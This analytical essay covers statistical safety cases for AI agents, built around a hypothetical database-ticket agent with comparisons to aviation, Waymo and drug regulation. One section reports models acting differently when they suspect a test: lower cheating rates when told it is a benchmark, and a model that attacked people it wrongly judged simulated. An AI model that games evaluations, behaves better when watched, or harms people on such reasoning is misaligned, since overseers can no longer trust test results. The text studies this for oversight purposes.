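In the ticket example, the scope might be routine tickets handled with the agent's current model, tools and permissions. The objective would be a loss rate below 1 in 10,000. The argument would cover why wrong deletions are rare, why restoration usually works, and why wrong deletions and failed restorations don't tend to occur together. The evidence would include the clean tickets, the restoration tests and the search for stray keys. A reviewer could then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the test included tickets from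 customers with unusually large databases.

Regulators differ over how much of the safety argument should be statistical. Western aviation regulators accept compliance with strict development practices as evidence against design faults, without a statistical demonstration (Bishop and colleagues, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach suits AI agents better, because good training practice is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave than good programming practice is of how conventional software will behave.

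Deciding what belongs to the system can also be difficult. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a system boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer can't control. If the ticket company leaves its cloud provider's backups outside the boundary, it can't use them to support its claimed loss rate. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific questions.

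In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, someone outside the team writes a dissenting report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

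These checks on a weak argument are sensible, but they do not supply the missing evidence. Because they apply to training, a company would also need a further argument for releasing the finished agent to customers.

### Can anyone make the case for a dangerous model?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes relying on safety cases to decide when AI companies must stop development. Under that policy, a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under strong pressure to let companies continue, and they would approve dangerous models.

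Westover also argues that a company can create danger without releasing anything, for example if someone steals its research. This is a good reason not to make safety cases the only check on AI development, but it isn't a reason to avoid using them for release decisions. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters and wants a science of it.

The best reply to the central objection is that, if the burden of proof is on the company, the lack of a compelling safety case is a reason to refuse release. Auditors who follow this rule only need to recognise that the argument for safety is inadequate, not prove that the model is dangerous. They would still be under pressure to approve it, but Westover's preferred alternatives, such as legal limits on using recent models for AI research, would face pressure too.

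That reply works only if auditors can recognise an inadequate argument and have the power to act on it. This matters because, under the formula from Bishop and colleagues, the risk in early use comes mostly from claims that are wrong. They recommend studying how often past safety claims have failed, and how badly. For highly capable AI there is hardly any such history, so a figure like 90% confidence would be little more than a guess.

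The ticket agent is a much easier case because its main harm is specific, the company can restrict its access, and restoration tests can show whether deleted data comes back. It seems possible to make a convincing case that this agent is safe if the model can't get around its restrictions. If the model might deliberately get around them, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, and Westover's objection also applies to the ticket agent.

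Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. The ticket company could do this by publishing its near misses, its failed restorations and the reasons for its 90% prior along with the clean test. An outsider whose prior was only 50% could then work out that the agent needs another 24,400 clean tickets.

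## When the agent or its surroundings change

The upper bounds in all of these designs apply to real use only if the agent and its tools, tickets and customers stay as they were during the test, and some of these soon change. For example, the model's developer may release a new version, a manager may rewrite the agent's instructions, a large customer may switch to different database software, or the engineers who approve the agent's commands may stop reading them closely. Most such changes probably have little effect on the failure rate, but a few could multiply it, and the company can't reliably tell in advance which ones.

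Suppose the agent has closed 30,000 tickets without destroying any data, so the upper bound on its loss rate is 1 in 10,000, half of the company's limit.

### New versions of the model

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. By November 11, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At that pace, a statistical certificate would cover the current version for only about ten weeks. If the company handles 100,000 tickets a year, it sees about 19,000 in that time. On live tickets, the 15,000-ticket failure-free test would take nearly eight weeks, and the 45,800-ticket test would take 24 weeks, by which time the developer would have released two more versions. The 880,000-ticket trial against the engineers would take almost nine years.

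The company could run the 45,800 tickets on copies of the databases in a few days, but it would need nearly 50 reviewers to finish the 3,800 hours of checking in two weeks. It could skip some versions instead, as long as the developer keeps the old version available.

Driverless cars collect exposure much faster. Waymo's published totals imply about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If each software version stayed on the road for ten weeks, it would cover about 39 million miles. Showing fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers takes about 14 million miles without such a crash, so ten weeks would be enough for that. But it would provide only a seventh of the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), says that Waymo's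 software and vehicles keep changing, so much of its record may come from cars unlike the present ones.

Insurers have to set a price anyway. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in the insured risk and blends a group's own record with the overall average. In simplified form, the weight on the group's own record is:

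Z = N · τ² / (N · τ² + 1)

N is the number of failures expected in the group's own record, and τ measures how much the logarithm of the failure rate varies between groups. Jang derives the formula for cities, but it also applies to versions. After 10,000 tickets at the engineers' rate, N is 1. The new version's own record then gets 8% of the weight if versions typically differ by about a third (τ = 0.3), and 55% if they typically differ by a factor of three (τ = 1.1).

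The estimate depends mostly on an assumption about how much versions differ, and measuring that difference would take many versions with many failures each. Jang had data on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, yet a city's own record got only 12% to 46% of the weight in its estimate. With a standard default prior, the predictions for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang chose a tighter prior, which made the predictions more usable but added no evidence about the new city.

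AI developers also argue from earlier versions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is unlikely in its new models, partly because of its experience with previous ones. It concedes that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Incidents during cybersecurity tests also made Anthropic less certain, so in its September system card it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

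The version under test may differ from the one customers get. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its observations dated from September 23 and concerned a snapshot it elsewhere called "Model 3 Early". That may not matter much for a broad judgement about what a model can do, but for a loss rate of 1 in 10,000, a few more weeks of training are enough to make it a different agent. The company should therefore test the exact version it will release.

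### Testing version after version until one passes

A company that tests every new version also gets more chances to certify an unsafe one. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, ten in a row have a 40% chance of producing at least one false certificate, the same as ten retests of a single bad agent. With a release every ten weeks, ten versions take about two years. The company deploys whichever version passes, so a false certificate puts an unsafe agent to work on live databases, and earlier correct rejections do not reduce the harm it can cause.

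One remedy is to cap the total risk across all attempts at 5% and allow each attempt half the risk of the one before. The total then stays below 5% however many versions the company tries, but each new attempt needs about 3,500 more clean tickets than the last. The final column is for an agent that fails on 0.5 tickets in 10,000, the rate the developers hope for.

| Attempt | Risk allowed | Clean tickets needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
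|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 18,400 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 21,900 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 25,400 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 32,300 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 49,600 | 8% |

Ten versions of a ticket agent, a few weeks apart, are closer to ten attempts at one approval than to ten separate products. Developers could still fairly object that they shouldn't need stronger evidence for a good tenth version because the first nine were faulty. Drug regulators don't ask a company for stronger evidence because its last nine drugs failed, though those were different drugs. A sensible compromise might be to restart the count only for a substantially new system and let someone outside the development team decide what qualifies. Under any rule, the company needs a record of every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

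Reusing the same tickets is worse. An agent at the unacceptable rate fails on about three tickets in 15,000. If the developers see those three and fix only them, the next run will show no failures, even though the agent may fail on new tickets as often as before. The company needs fresh tickets for each attempt, or at least tickets that the developers have never seen.

### Instructions, tools and memory

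The loss rate can jump even when the model stays the same. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong table on 1 ticket in 1,000, but the company recovers 95% of these tables from a recycle bin. The loss rate is then 0.5 per 10,000 tickets. If a software update makes deletion permanent by default, the rate rises to 10 per 10,000. A test that compares only the agent's commands would not detect the increase, because the commands are the same as before.

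A better check compares what the commands do. The company can take the 30,000 tickets it reviewed under the old setup, run them again under the new one, and have a program compare the final state of each database and its backups. Where the two states match, the earlier review still holds. If they differ on 5% of tickets, people have to review 1,500 tickets, which takes 125 hours instead of 2,500. The company still runs as many tickets as in a full test, so it saves only review time. The method also suits small changes to the agent's instructions. For example, a new rule to close every ticket within an hour could make the agent stop asking customers when something is unclear.

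Memory affects how the company should count exposure. Suppose the agent keeps notes for 2,000 tickets before the company clears them. The 30,000 test tickets then contain only 15 complete histories. Corrupted notes could lead the agent to destroy one database after another, and 15 clean histories can only put an upper bound of 18% on the share of histories in which this happens. Clearing the notes every 50 tickets would turn the same test into 600 histories and lower the bound to 0.5%. It would also end any corruption within 50 tickets.

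If the agent updates its model from each day's work, the version in use is always newer than the tested one. The company could freeze the model between scheduled updates and treat each update as a new version.

### New kinds of tickets

Suppose a tenth of the tickets become requests to move a database to another cloud provider. The company has tested the agent on only 300 of these, all without a loss. By the rule of three, the loss rate on the new kind could be as high as 1 in 100, or 100 in 10,000. If the old bound of 1 in 10,000 still holds for the other 90% of tickets, the overall bound per 10,000 tickets is:

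0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

The bound has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, more than five times the limit, although the agent has never destroyed anything. It rose because the company knows far less about the agent's current work than about its old work, and the increase isn't evidence that the agent has become more dangerous.

The company has two fairly easy ways to get back under the limit. It could test the agent on about 2,700 of the new tickets. If there were no losses, that would bound the loss rate on new tickets at 11 in 10,000 and the overall rate at 2 in 10,000. Or it could send most of the new tickets to engineers. If the rest made up only 1% of the agent's work, the overall bound would be just under 2 in 10,000 with no further testing.

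A kind of ticket that the company has never tested is much harder to deal with, because the data don't rule out the agent failing on every one. If such tickets make up 10 in 10,000 of the total, they add 10 in 10,000 to the bound. That is too pessimistic as a prediction, but the company needs evidence or an argument about the untested kind to lower the bound.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how common unseen kinds of ticket are. The chance that the next ticket is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tickets. If 60 kinds appeared once each in the 30,000 tickets, about 20 tickets in 10,000 will be of a new kind. The company could have a program recognise unfamiliar tickets and pass them to an engineer. Even if the program caught 95% of them, those it missed would make up 1 in 10,000 of all tickets and use up half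 of the company's limit. The estimate also assumes that customers keep sending the same mix of tickets, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a new product or a new type of customer.

### Reweighting the results

When the mix of work changes but the kinds stay the same, the company can reuse its old results by reweighting them, much as importance sampling does:

overall rate = Σ wₖ · fₖ / nₖ

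Here wₖ is the new share of kind k, and the agent had fₖ losses in nₖ tests of that kind. To get a bound, the company replaces fₖ/nₖ with an upper bound for each kind, as in the cloud-moves example.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to work out the shares for a railway line, where weather, track layout, signals, crossings and people combine in too many ways to list by hand. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another (snow needs cold weather, for example). An algorithm then fills in the probability of every combination. Engineers can use the finished model to draw representative tests, decide how many are enough, and reweight results that developers collected for other purposes.

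The weak point is the dependencies between features. Suppose 5% of tickets involve very large databases, 5% involve customers with unusual backup arrangements, and the agent destroys data on 1 in 100 tickets that have both features. If the features are independent, they occur together on 0.25% of tickets and add 0.25 in 10,000 to the loss rate. If they always occur together, they do so on 5% of tickets and add 5 in 10,000. Each feature is equally common in both cases, but the agent is acceptable in the first and far over the limit in the second. For rare combinations there are few records to show which case is true, so the engineers often have to rely on judgement.

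Reweighting also assumes that the tests of each kind were typical of that kind. If developers tested mostly small tables because those were convenient, changing the shares will not correct the result. The company would also have to recalculate the shares from recent tickets every month or so.

### Waymo's suspension from freeways

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries.

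Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only in California. Waymo still paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, but it kept running on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered Californian passengers freeway trips in November 2025. In May 2026, similar incidents led to an earlier restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the department said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones.

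Waymo's finding of 82% fewer injury crashes covers only surface streets, so the suspension doesn't contradict it. But the suspension does show how little can be inferred from that finding about other conditions. Freeway construction is ordinary, but closures differ in their arrangement of cones, signs and workers, and a car may travel a long way between them. Miles are therefore a poor unit of exposure for this hazard. If a car met one active closure every 1,000 freeway miles (an invented figure), a million miles would include about 1,000 closures. Even if the car entered none of them, the upper bound would be 3 wrongful entries per 1,000 closures.

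Because copies share faults, the entry of three cars at Burlingame is also closer to one failure than to three.

Waymo has to show California's regulator that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Incidents continued after the May corrections, which suggests that a repair needs to be tested in conditions like those that revealed the fault. For instance, Waymo could set up 300 varied closures on a test track. If the cars entered none of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 100 for closures of that type. That bound is modest, but the test would be much more informative than another million miles of open freeway.

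Narrowing the operating conditions let the regulator remove the hazard while more than half a million weekly rides continued on surface streets. Similarly, if the ticket company finds a problem with cloud moves, it can stop assigning those tickets to the agent and keep using it for the others.

### People who adapt to the agent

The people around the agent change too, often because it works well. Suppose an engineer has to approve every deletion and catches 90% of the wrong ones during the test. After six months in which nearly every command was fine, the engineer approves them more quickly and catches only 60%. The share of wrong deletions that get through has risen from 10% to 40%, so a loss rate that was 0.5 in 10,000 is now at the company's limit of 2 in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

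Customers may start writing shorter, vaguer tickets once they get used to the agent working out what they mean. Colleagues may give it harder work because it did the easy work well. These shifts are gradual, and each may look like a sign of success.

Deliberate attackers are a harder case. The test measures how often the agent fails on tickets drawn from ordinary work, but an attacker who finds one wording that makes it delete the wrong table will use that wording every time. A low failure rate on ordinary tickets therefore does not bound the losses from attacks. The company has to rely on skilled testers and on permissions that limit the damage an attack can do.

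### Behaviour that differs under test

AI models can recognise a test and sometimes act differently because of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, gives the results of its tests of new models before release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

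That figure leaves testers with few cases in which the model didn't mention a possible test. In the 45,800-ticket test, the other 4% would be about 1,800 tickets. Even if all of them were clean, they would bound the loss rate no tighter than about 16 in 10,000. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. The figure alone doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, because a model that also wonders about a test in 96% of real jobs would not be distinguishing tests from real work.

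Anthropic looked inside the model for such unwritten suspicions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that in 43% of the transcripts from the automated audit of Mythos 5.2, internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change this awareness caused in the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because Anthropic needs that estimate to convert a loss rate in a test into a loss rate in use.

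A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often models cheated on a task that tempted them to, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative and chose the task because it was the most likely to show a change. If an agent's loss rate fell by the same proportion as Fable 5.2's cheating rate whenever it recognised a test, an agent at the company's limit would have a 54% chance of passing the 15,000-ticket test, instead of 5%.

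*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the other direction. It compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

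The two findings are compatible, since the line about measuring agent behaviour gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the purpose. Together they mean the company can't apply a standard correction, because it doesn't know in advance whether its test makes the agent look better or worse. It could measure the gap by comparing near misses in the test and in early use. With about 100 near misses in each, it could detect a difference of roughly a third or more. At one near miss per 100 tickets, that takes 10,000 tickets of real use, so the company would get most of the answer after release.

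A model's belief that a situation is artificial shouldn't excuse what it does there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. They found that the model often reasoned that these people were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. The ticket company should count every database the agent destroys in a test, whatever the agent believed about it.

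When an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is less reliable evidence than its bad behaviour. No test can bound behaviour that changes after the test ends.

### How medicine handles altered products

Drug makers often alter a product after approval, for instance by moving production to a new factory, and they don't usually repeat the original trials. For biological drugs, which are made by living cells, they do a comparability exercise under a 2004 guideline shared by American, European and Japanese regulators. The maker has to show that the product is highly similar before and after the change, and that existing knowledge is good enough to predict that any differences will not harm patients. If laboratory data aren't enough, the maker runs further studies in animals or people.

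This approach can miss rare harms. In 1998, the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced a human blood protein in the formula with a different stabiliser. Some patients then developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. In 2004, Charles Bennett and colleagues estimated that there were 18 such cases per 100,000 patient-years with the new formula and 6 with the old one. Researchers have proposed several causes, including substances that leached from the syringes' rubber stoppers. At the higher rate, a follow-up study of 1,000 patient-years would have had 0.18 cases on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would have required nearly 17,000 patient-years.

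A bridging study addresses a change of patients rather than product. A regulator in a new country may accept a drug's foreign trials together with a smaller local study of whether the drug works similarly there. The international guideline on these studies suggests about 300 patients when serious side effects in the range of 1% are a concern. This follows the rule of three, with the same numbers as the 300 cloud moves.

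Bridging therefore works well for common effects, but for rare ones it relies on an argument that nothing relevant has changed. Pharmacologists can often make that argument because they know how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug. Nobody can yet explain a new model's behaviour in similar detail, so an agent developer has a weaker case for carrying over old results after changing the model. The case may be good after a change to a well-understood part, such as a permission setting.

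### Change control plans

Software for medical devices changes too often for a full review each time. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency finalised guidance on these predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how they might interact. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The device must keep its original intended use. If an update fails its planned tests, the manufacturer doesn't release it.

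For the ticket agent, the main question is whether a limited test, fixed in advance, would catch the harm that a change might cause.

| Change | Could it fit a plan? | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter permissions | Yes | Same final database states on old tickets |
| New wording in the instructions | Usually | The same comparison, with people reviewing every difference |
| A new kind of ticket, up to 1% of the work | Yes, with an enforced cap | 300 clean tickets of that kind |
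| A new model | Only if the plan repeats the whole test | 18,400 clean tickets at the first attempt, more at each later one |
| Memory that lasts from ticket to ticket | No | A new test that covers complete histories |
| Permission to delete backups | No | A new safety argument |

The plan also needs to limit the total effect of changes. Adding one new kind of ticket that makes up 1% of the work raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to almost 2 in 10,000, and adding a second would raise it to almost 3 in 10,000. Each change might pass its own check even though their combined effect exceeds the limit, so the company should compare every update with the original certified agent and recalculate the overall bound.

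### What monitoring would have to detect

A staged release limits the damage from a bad change, but it measures rare losses slowly. A new version that gets 5% of the company's 100,000 tickets a year handles about 420 in a month. At the unacceptable rate, the chance of seeing even one loss in that month is 8%, so a stopping rule for harm can't help much because there are usually no losses to count.

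The company can detect other changes sooner. If cloud moves rise from 1% of tickets to 10%, the monthly count in the small group goes from about 4 to 42, too large a jump to put down to chance. A tenfold rise in near misses would be just as clear, but a doubling from 4 to 8 could be chance. To check whether the engineers are still paying attention, the company could plant 20 dangerous commands a month on a safe copy. If the number they catch falls from about 18 to 12, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

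Some changes can be detected without statistics. A program can record the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions every day and raise an alarm if any of them differs from the certified set. It could also catch the change in the recycle bin by deleting a dummy table each morning and trying to restore it. This test takes little effort and would reveal the fault on the first day, whereas counting destroyed databases might take months.

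Real losses still take time to surface. If data must be missing for 30 days before they count as lost, a company that gives a new version 5% of the work for a month must wait another month to know the result. If new versions arrive every ten weeks, that leaves about a week and a half before the next one, so the company might do better to adopt one version in three and test it properly.
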